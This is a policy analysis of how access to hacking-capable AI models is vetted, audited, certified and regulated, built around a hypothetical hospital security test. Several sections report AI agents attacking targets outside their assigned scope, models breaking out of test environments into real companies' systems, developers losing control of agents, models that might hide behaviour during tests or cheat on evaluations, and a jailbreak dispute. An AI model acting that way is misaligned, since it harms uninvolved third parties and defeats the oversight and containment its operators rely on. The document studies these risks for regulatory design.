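Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began by choosing the users itself. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in April, the company said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

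When Anthropic added partners in June, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This approach selects users by how much damage an attack on their code would do, which makes sense when access is scarce. A hospital benefits indirectly, because the makers of its operating systems fix flaws in them. But nobody in such a programme will find the kind of weakness the hospital hired the firm to look for, such as a password its staff forgot to change.

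Smaller organisations apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded to three tiers in October 2026. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days and places each applicant in the highest tier that the application supports. It considers whether the work is defensive, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether someone could divert the capability or force the applicant to share it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth for the top tier, which existing Glasswing members join automatically.

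| Tier | Who may apply | Who decides | Could the hospital's firm use it for the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | OpenAI | Yes, with the hospital's explicit permission, but the model would refuse most of the advanced steps |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | OpenAI | Probably, if the firm's own staff run the model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals on paid plans and organisations | Anthropic | Only after separate approval of the service, for which the firm must apply as an organisation |
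| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Anthropic | Only after separate approval of the service |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Anthropic, with the US government | Only after separate approval of the service |

The last column matters because a security firm works on other people's networks. OpenAI allows tests of systems that the user has explicit authority to test, but bars "customer-facing workflows", and a test for a paying hospital could fall under either rule. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. Before testing the hospital's network, the firm would have to register its testing as a managed service, have a company officer sign off on it, and get Anthropic's approval. It could then give the hospital only a finished report.

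### Refusal without appeal

In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that its verification process "does not support retries or appeals". By late November a failed applicant could try again if the process offered another attempt, but OpenAI's support staff still could not overrule a decision or describe the checks behind it. Anthropic more helpfully publishes the general grounds on which it refuses people, but its programme page sets out no appeal either.

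Two unverified posts on OpenAI's community forum describe the effect. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI refused them for personal research unconnected with their job. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing existing access through an error by OpenAI, reapplying as instructed and failing the new check. OpenAI confirms that it removed access from some individual accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told those users to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

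The companies have a reason not to explain refusals, because an explanation tells a fraudster what to fix in the next application. That justifies withholding details from the applicant but not from an independent reviewer, who could see the reasons without passing them on. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets these tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. At present, a refusal only keeps the hospital's firm from using one supplier's tool. If a statute allowed intrusion systems only for users whom a provider had approved, a refusal could close the business, and the decision would be made by a company that profits from approvals and takes the blame for mistakes. A legislature that gives a provider's approval legal force should require a deadline, reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company,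 as it would for a licence.

### The June 2026 order

Governments can also decide which users get a capability. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-release model in the same class as Mythos. RUSI reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend "all access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order relied on export controls and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

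Late that night Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard, if applied to the whole industry, would stop companies from releasing any new models.

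The government did not publish its letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). RUSI describes a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic (2026) later replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It said that every model it tested, including several of its own earlier models and some from competitors, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If so, the order restricted a capability that people could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, and outsiders cannot compare them with the government's reasons without the letter.

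After talks at the G7 summit, President Trump said the company was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and Anthropic began working on a way to rate the severity of flaws in models. Access later returned, and by October Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 to subscribers and Mythos 5.1 to security professionals it had verified.

The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but they lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic said this was "to ensure compliance", and the most likely explanation is that it had no quick way to tell Americans from foreigners. An internet address shows roughly where a user is and a payment card shows who pays, but neither shows nationality. A business customer may also share one account among hundreds of employees from many countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to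 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they now need controls for assessing users' nationality.

Even an accurate nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 200,000 are foreign nationals, and a quick check catches 99% of those. It still lets 2,000 through, and an order to suspend "all access" makes no obvious allowance for them. Shutting off access for everyone blocks 800,000 lawful users but doesn't violate any order. A company that is held responsible for missing foreign nationals but not for blocking lawful users will choose the shutdown. An exemption may therefore protect no one on the day it takes effect if it depends on a fact that can't be checked quickly.

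A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring only that the provider take reasonable steps, and by giving it a few days to do so unless the danger is immediate. The law can also assign the check to whoever already has the information. Employers often have records of their staff's nationality, so a business customer could certify its own users faster than a model provider could investigate them, but this requires trusting the customer.

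Some conditions, such as the network owner's consent, are easier to check than nationality. If the law allowed tests with that consent, the provider could send the hospital a code to publish at its own web address. This would take minutes and expose most forged consent letters, but somebody would still have to confirm which other network addresses belong to the hospital.

The shutdown also counts in favour of vetted access. Anthropic could withdraw both models within hours because they ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. That speed would have been valuable if the reported flaw had been as serious as the government feared. But it is also a risk for anyone who depends on the model. RUSI warns that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes, and a firm halfway through a security test of a hospital could lose its tool before it had fixed the vulnerabilities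 it found.

### Matching credentials to answers

OpenAI and Anthropic check a user once and then loosen the safeguards on a whole field of work. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, instead proposes credentials that each unlock a particular kind of answer. A developer would define risk categories in advance, such as advanced virology or advanced cybersecurity. As the model answered, a classifier would detect whether the answer fell into one of them, and if it did, the system would check whether the user held the matching credential. A virologist could get answers about virology and the hospital's tester could get answers about hacking, but neither could get answers in the other's field.

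Wybitul argues that existing safeguards rely on what users write to judge their situation. Someone who writes "I work at a hospital" may be lying, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into questions that each look like coursework. Confirmation from an employer is harder to fake, and it still applies when the questions arrive one at a time.

The first version would have only two categories of answers. Everyday answers would require no check. For high-risk answers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, users would need an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of their institution, which an outside identity company would collect. If the classifier labelled an answer high-risk with high confidence, an unverified user would get a refusal explaining which credential to obtain. If its confidence was low, the model would continue and the system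 would log the exchange for review. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone, including verified users.

Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model itself. A separate filter has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors and can miss answers it should catch. Developers would instead train a small module inside the model on the virology examples, along with a gate that opens whenever an answer needs that module and triggers the credential check. Since the model needs the module to answer well, disguising the topic should no longer help users avoid the check. Wybitul presents this as a hypothesis, and the method behind it, gradient routing, has shown promise only in smaller models.

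Stolen credentials are the easiest way to attack such a scheme. The email check in the first version offers little protection, because a thief who controls an employee's mailbox can answer the confirmation message. OpenAI goes further and requires individual Daybreak users to register at least one physical security key whose secret nobody can copy, though they may also keep other passkeys for signing in. Anthropic is also phasing out the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach its models, and until mid-December those in its lowest tier expire every seven days. Neither measure helps if an attacker takes over a tester's computer after sign-in.

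A real employee with a bad purpose is harder to stop, because an employer can confirm that someone works in its laboratory but not why they asked a particular question. Wybitul's logs would help investigators afterwards, and knowing that their real names are logged should deter some people. For hacking, the system could also limit the credential to a specific job. If it covered only the hospital's network addresses for two weeks, a corrupt tester could do much less harm with it. Virology has no equivalent list of permitted targets, so the proposal protects less well there.

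Researchers without an institution fail the test for high-risk answers. Wybitul acknowledges that unequal access is a drawback of the scheme. The company programmes are somewhat more open to these researchers. Individuals can apply for the lower tiers, and Anthropic explicitly includes independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. But neither company accepts individual applications for the tiers meant for advanced break-in tests. One remedy would be to accept other evidence, such as a record of flaws that software makers have confirmed and fixed, though this would do little for beginners.

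The proposal fails for open-weight models, whose developers publish the full model for anyone to download. Credential checks run on the provider's servers, so a person running a private copy doesn't have to pass them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites research that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The paper adds that a developer who has published a model can no longer monitor it, update its safeguards or revoke access. If gradient routing confined dangerous knowledge to one module, a developer could publish the model without that module, but legitimate virologists who downloaded it would lack that knowledge too.

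Toh and Jain conclude that nobody should publish the weights of the most capable models, and that regulators or an independent standards body, rather than developers, should set the access tiers. These changes would address part of RUSI's complaint about accountability, but they would not recall models already in circulation. RUSI reports that some open models are approaching the leading closed ones in hacking tests, though closed models remain better at the hardest exploitation work. Vetted access to a closed model therefore gives defenders a head start whose length depends on what other developers publish. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it similarly predicted that such capabilities would soon spread.

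### The user passes and the system strays

All these checks concern the user. But an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions, can do something that an honest, well-qualified user never asked for.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were in simulation, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

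Those rates may not carry over to a real hospital, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Red users. But vetting is meant to loosen the filters, so a vetted tester's conditions are closer to the institute's than an ordinary customer's are. The specimen licence for the hospital test allowed the system to contact an unlisted network in fewer than one run in 1,000. A rate of 29.2% is more than 290 times that limit. If the firm ran its system three times at that rate, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65% (1 − 0.708³ ≈ 0.65), compared with about 18% at the older model's rate.

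OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means the model pursues something its user did not intend. Its response set stricter conditions on the user than on the agent. It required individuals to adopt security keys, but only "strongly" encouraged customers to turn on auto-review, a feature of its Codex coding tool that examines risky actions before the agent takes them. It also advised customers to isolate the agent and specify which systems it can access. A firm that ignored these recommendations would still have a valid approval.

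The contract puts much of the risk on the firm. OpenAI's terms make a business responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, and require it to cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if that use breaks the programme's rules. If the agent moves from the hospital's network into the computers of the company that maintains its scanners, the firm may have to pay for the damage, even though it chose neither the target nor the attack. OpenAI trained the model and knows far more about how often it goes beyond its assigned targets. A firm with modest insurance might not be able to pay, and the scanner company never agreed to any of these terms.

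A statute that relies on vetted access should therefore make permission depend on the system as well as the user. It could require a recent test of how often that version of the model goes beyond its assigned targets, run with the vetted user's filter settings because the public version is a different product. It could also require a gateway, run by someone other than the firm, that blocks every network address the hospital has not listed. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment in July, so the gateway would also need to be tested against a system that is trying to get past it.

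## Outside certifiers: governments, auditors and private bodies

Someone has to test that gateway and measure how often the system strays. A legislature may prefer an outsider, because the security firm wants to start work at the hospital and the model's developer wants to sell the firm access. The outsider could be a public agency, a government-approved private body, or an auditor the developer hires.

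A public agency can demand access by statute and does not depend on developers for its income. But it has to recruit people who could earn more at the companies they inspect, and it may still be subject to pressure from ministers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the American federal government could run a serious auditing system because no state can match its resources or its experience of making rules. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would be in charge, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

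Private bodies can hire more freely, but few exist. In a letter opposing one of California's audit bills, four trade associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or settled rules of professional conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the letter. The associations' members would have to pay for audits, so the associations have an interest in calling them premature. Still, requiring audits by law doesn't ensure that there are enough competent auditors to do them.

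| | Public agency | Government-approved private body | Auditor the developer hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the statute lets it demand | Depends on the statute or the contract | Depends on the contract, unless a statute adds to it |
| Expertise | Can see classified information, but struggles to match industry pay | Can specialise, and the government checks its competence | Varies, and the developer judges its competence |
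| Speed | Slow to write rules, and applications may queue | Faster if several bodies have spare staff | Usually fastest, because the contract sets the dates |
| Independence | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else next year |
| Accountability | Courts and the legislature | Can lose its approval | Contract, reputation and any professional rules |

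### What California approves

Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California's Government Operations Agency will designate private bodies as "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether the companies it assesses have any control over it.

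The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. These procedures must take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an organisation that tests an intrusion system may hold a copy that attackers would want to steal. The statute gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to finish these rules, but an executive order Newsom signed nine days later moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

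Under SB 813, California will approve verification organisations but not the AI models they examine. The bill sets no pass mark or standard form of certificate, does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation, and requires the agency to state that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. Suppose the hospital's firm hires a verification organisation to count how often its intrusion system contacts the wrong network. The organisation can report the count, but no rule under SB 813 determines whether contacting the wrong network in one run out of 1,000 is acceptable, and no permission depends on the result.

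A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the wider group of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

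A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This clearly includes checking whether a developer followed its testing procedure, but it may not include the work of a specialist who attacks the model to see what it can do, even though a law on dangerous capabilities would depend more on that work.

### From a shield to a piece of evidence

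Senator Jerry McNerney's original bill would have given certificates much greater legal force. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model would have had an affirmative defence if the model had a certificate from one of these bodies at the time. Only claims of intentional misconduct could have overcome the defence.

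The defence would have covered the developer, the business using the model and the end user, even if all of them had been careless. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Businesses would also have had a reason not to investigate a certified model, since what they learned might help to prove intent.

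The only penalty for certifiers would have been losing their designation. The attorney general could have revoked it if a model they certified caused significant harm, even if they had done their work well. A certifier that had approved 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing such harm, would have had a 63% chance of facing possible revocation within a year (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). It would therefore have had a strong incentive to argue that any harm was minor or that the model had not caused it.

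Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of bodies would qualify. Trade associations, consumer lawyers and child-safety campaigners opposed the bill for different reasons. The consumer lawyers pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards, so the bill's defence would matter most when the certifier's standards were poor.

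In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. This was a major concession, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, and such a presumption gives the developer little extra protection.

By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI standards (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not understand every industry that uses AI. The final text does not include a commission.

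| Version of SB 813 | Who sets the terms for certifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general, who cannot modify a certifier's plan | Complete defence for everyone, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general, through regulations that include conflict-of-interest rules | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
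| June 2026 | A seven-member commission, which also writes minimum and advanced safety standards | Missing a standard does not by itself create liability |
| September 2026, as signed | Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case; missing a standard still does not by itself create liability |

Mondaq says the final wording suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it considers the meaning unclear. The clause makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, whatever the auditor found. But if an auditor warned a developer that its model went outside its assigned networks and the developer released it anyway, the scanner company could use the audit report to show that the developer knew of the problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against a voluntary audit. The Texas safe harbour, by contrast, rewards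 a company for finding its own violation.

The clause also applies only to lawsuits alleging that an AI system caused harm. If California banned intrusion systems and prosecuted the hospital's firm for having one, SB 813 would not give the firm's audit any special weight.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

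The audit mainly checks whether the developer publishes and follows the safety plan that the statute requires. A developer could therefore get a good report by following a plan that commits it to little. Bullock says xAI, for example, complies with California's similar publication rules by describing its precautions in cursory and general terms.

The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits twice a year. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026 to get comments before introducing the bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, receive their findings and refer problems to the attorney general. Auditors would judge both whether a developer complied with the act and whether its precautions were adequate.

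The draft gives these audits only limited legal effect. The center could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen to a developer that cooperated fully and then ignored the auditor's advice. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that companies would not need government approval before releasing a model. Neither Bullock nor the Forum mentions any protection from lawsuits for audited companies, and the Forum notes that state product liability law would still apply.

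The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development, almost certainly including the Illinois audits. Companies would face more frequent audits under federal rules, but if an auditor concluded that a model could hack into hospitals without human direction, the developer could probably still release it. Bullock proposes giving the center express power to act on inadequate precautions, and the draft needs such a power if its audits are to do more than inform the government.

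### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

If audits are voluntary, a legislature has to give developers a reason to accept them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposes protection from lawsuits. The government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could choose to accept oversight from one of them. A developer that met that body's heightened standard of care could not be held liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for customers' misuse of its models.

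Ball argues that government rules go out of date too quickly, because companies change their models almost weekly. He says competing private bodies could try different methods, and a developer that disliked all of them could stay under ordinary liability law. Because models change so often, he also wants regulation to focus on companies instead of individual models. McNerney's amendments, by contrast, required certifiers to approve specific models and applications. A company-wide certificate doesn't lapse with every update, but a hospital learns less from it about the particular system that will enter its network.

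Ball's protection is much narrower than the one in McNerney's 2025 bill. If a criminal used a certified model to attack the hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer under either scheme. But if the model got into the scanner company's computers without being directed to while an honest tester was using it, the developer would be open to a claim under Ball's scheme, because no customer had misused the model, but not under the 2025 bill.

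LawAI considers such protection a risky bet while understanding of the risks and remedies is still poor. If the certifier's standard fails to cover a danger, the victims bear the loss and the certified developer has less financial reason to look further. According to the Senate committee's analysis, certifiers competing for clients also have an incentive to lower their standards. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would have to work from the start, because developers would already have their protection.

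A simplified example shows when the trade helps. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 4% chance of happening. A certificate requires measures that cost $10 million and lower the chance by two percentage points. Extra monitoring, which the certificate does not require, costs $5 million and lowers the chance by one more point. Each firm minimizes its expected cost, and certification fully protects a firm from lawsuits.

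| Firm's assets | Chance of an accident under liability alone | With protection for certified firms | With compulsory measures and full liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| $300 million | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The richer firm would have bought both precautions to avoid paying damages, so protection makes it less careful. The poorer firm can't lose more than $300 million, so liability alone would not make it buy either precaution, but it will spend $10 million to escape an expected loss of $12 million. The leading developers resemble the richer firm for ordinary accidents and the poorer one for a catastrophe that costs more than they own. This favours limiting any protection to losses too large for the developer to pay, though victims would still give up whatever they could have recovered.

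Making the measures compulsory and keeping full liability works at least as well for both firms. A coalition of Californian campaign groups proposed something similar in 2025, asking legislators to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm. Ball's best reply is that a legislature may not know which measures to require and will be slow to correct its mistakes. But the legislature can leave the choice of measures to others by requiring every large developer to use an approved auditor and letting the auditors update their methods.

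California dropped the protection but kept audits voluntary, so developers have little reason to hire the organisations it approves. In November 2026 a panel convened by Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and that testing would continue through training, development and deployment.

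### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Even when audits are compulsory, an auditor depends on the developer if the developer can replace it the next year. In October 2026 Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). SB 813 lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess market-rate fees but bans fees that depend on the result. The ban doesn't remove the pressure, because an auditor paid a fixed fee can still fear losing next year's contract. Developers also pay their auditors under the Illinois system, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause the least trouble.

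In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a remedy, conducted with the state regulator and involving 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

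For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Because the changes were combined, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

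An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest. The Californian panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. It also proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. A surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive, so California should adopt it only if the law also sets a minimum amount of testing.

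Back-checks, in which a second auditor repeats the first one's measurement, are harder to apply to AI models. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. Two honest auditors could therefore get very different results unless the law fixed the method first.

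Records of individual runs are easier to check. Suppose a laboratory claims that the hospital firm's system stayed within its networks in all 3,000 test runs, but it actually left them in five. If a second laboratory examines the network logs of 600 runs chosen at random, it has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). This check works only if someone other than the original laboratory keeps the logs. A reviewer could use AI tools to read all 3,000 logs, but would then have to trust the tools.

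Random assignment is also weaker when there are few auditors. With four qualified bodies and two audits a year, each body would audit the same developer every two years on average, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Gujarat's auditors measured gases against a known legal limit, whereas AI auditors often have to decide what to measure. The plants presumably cut their pollution because the regulator could act on more honest reports. Honest AI audits will achieve less if no authority clearly has the power to act on their findings, as under the federal draft.

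### How much the auditor sees

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) calls for giving auditors deep, secure access to information that developers do not publish. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest level, auditors verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

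A licensing law could use such levels to distinguish stronger certificates from weaker ones. If the hospital's firm rents a well-understood tool for a week, a short audit of how often it strays may be enough. A developer training a model that might hide its behaviour during tests should need a higher level, with at least the access that OpenAI gave METR. The certificate should specify what the auditor received, so that the licensing authority can judge how thorough the audit was.

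Developers have accepted parts of this in principle. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Under it, outside evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review identifying any disagreement with the company's conclusions, without revealing confidential details. The framework also proposes paying evaluators from government or pooled funds. Newsom's executive order went further and asked experts to study placing independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

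Monitors inside a laboratory can see problems early and don't have to take a copy of the model elsewhere. But they may come to share the outlook of the people they work with every day, so the law should require them to rotate.

### When the test is the attack

OpenAI's models were being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems that year during misconfigured evaluations, some of them run by an outside partner. Using an outside tester therefore does not remove the danger, and may add to it if the developer and the tester each assume that the other has checked the test environment's connections.

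The specimen licence for the hospital test exempts the laboratory from the ban on holding or running the system. That exemption should apply only in an environment that someone other than the laboratory has inspected. The laboratory should still have to pay for damage outside that environment, because outsiders such as the scanner company gain nothing from the test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it misled the public about safety and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered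 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published technical and independent reports on it.

No court has ruled on the claims. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the state also wants an order changing how OpenAI tests and the profits from any unlawful conduct, which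 probably matter more to the company.

Bonta's case concerns a developer's responsibility for its own models. Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside evaluator runs the test, because the developer made the model and the evaluator built the environment. Making only the evaluator liable would encourage it to check its network connections, but many evaluators are small. If a test causes $40 million of damage and the evaluator has $6 million in insurance and assets, at least $34 million of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. Few evaluators would accept that risk, except perhaps those with the least to lose.

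The developer should have to compensate victims in full, even if they cannot prove carelessness. It knows most about what the model can do and usually has more money, and victims are unlikely to discover what went wrong inside a closed test. If the evaluator ignored the containment rules, the developer could recover part of the compensation from it, up to the amount of insurance the law required. The evaluator would also risk losing its approval, so it would still have good reason to check its connections.

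Developers could fairly object to being held liable for an evaluator's mistake. But those who chose their evaluator could have inspected its environment before handing over the model. Liability might also lead developers to supply a weaker version of the model or allow less access, which would make the audit less useful. To prevent this, the law would have to specify what the evaluator must receive, as Illinois begins to do.

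The objection is much stronger if the state assigns the evaluator, as the Californian panel suggests and as Gujarat's regulator did. A developer that must hand its model to a body it did not choose cannot refuse when the environment looks unsafe. In that case, the law should let the developer demand an independent inspection before the test starts. If the state orders the test despite a documented fault, it should pay for any damage the fault causes beyond the evaluator's insurance. The same rule should apply when a public agency runs the test, since the scanner company's losses don't depend on who ran it.

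## Developers certifying their own systems

A legislature could let a developer test its own model and sign the certificate, which would avoid handing the model to outsiders. California considered this in early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models. The argument for self-certification has three premises, each open to a serious objection.

One premise of self-certification is that developers know their systems best. A developer has the model, its training data and the engineers who built it, and can start testing on the day training ends. An outside laboratory starts later and sees less. But the developer knows which tests its model would fail, and it chooses what to measure and how to score the result. The scoring rule alone can change a result, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so a developer could pick a favorable figure without lying.

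The state often lacks the staff and access to test advanced models itself, which is another premise of the argument for self-certification. But the developer doesn't have to do the certifying, since the law could require an independent auditor.

The last premise is that punishment for false statements keeps developers honest. That works only if someone discovers the false statements, and a state drawn to self-certification because it lacks the staff to test models will also struggle to check certificates, which makes self-certification easier to abuse.

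Punishing lies also does nothing about honest claims that rest on weak evidence. Suppose the hospital's security firm certifies that its intrusion system contacts the wrong network in fewer than one run in 1,000. Its engineers sincerely believe the claim, and all 200 of their test runs were clean. But a system that contacted the wrong network in one run in 200, five times the certified limit, would still have a 37% chance of producing 200 clean runs (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37), so the hospital learns very little from the certification.

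### From safety determination to exemption

SB 1047 began with a strong form of self-certification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the version of 20 March, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to models of similar performance. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

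Under the bill, a capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model autonomously doing something criminal, and threats of comparable severity. The hospital's firm trains no models that large, so the bill would have applied to the company whose model it rents.

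A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, with its reasons, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the bill's duties. A developer that could not make the determination had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and follow a written safety protocol. It could then train the model unless an unreasonable risk of disaster remained, and it could make the determination later if the finished model passed its tests.

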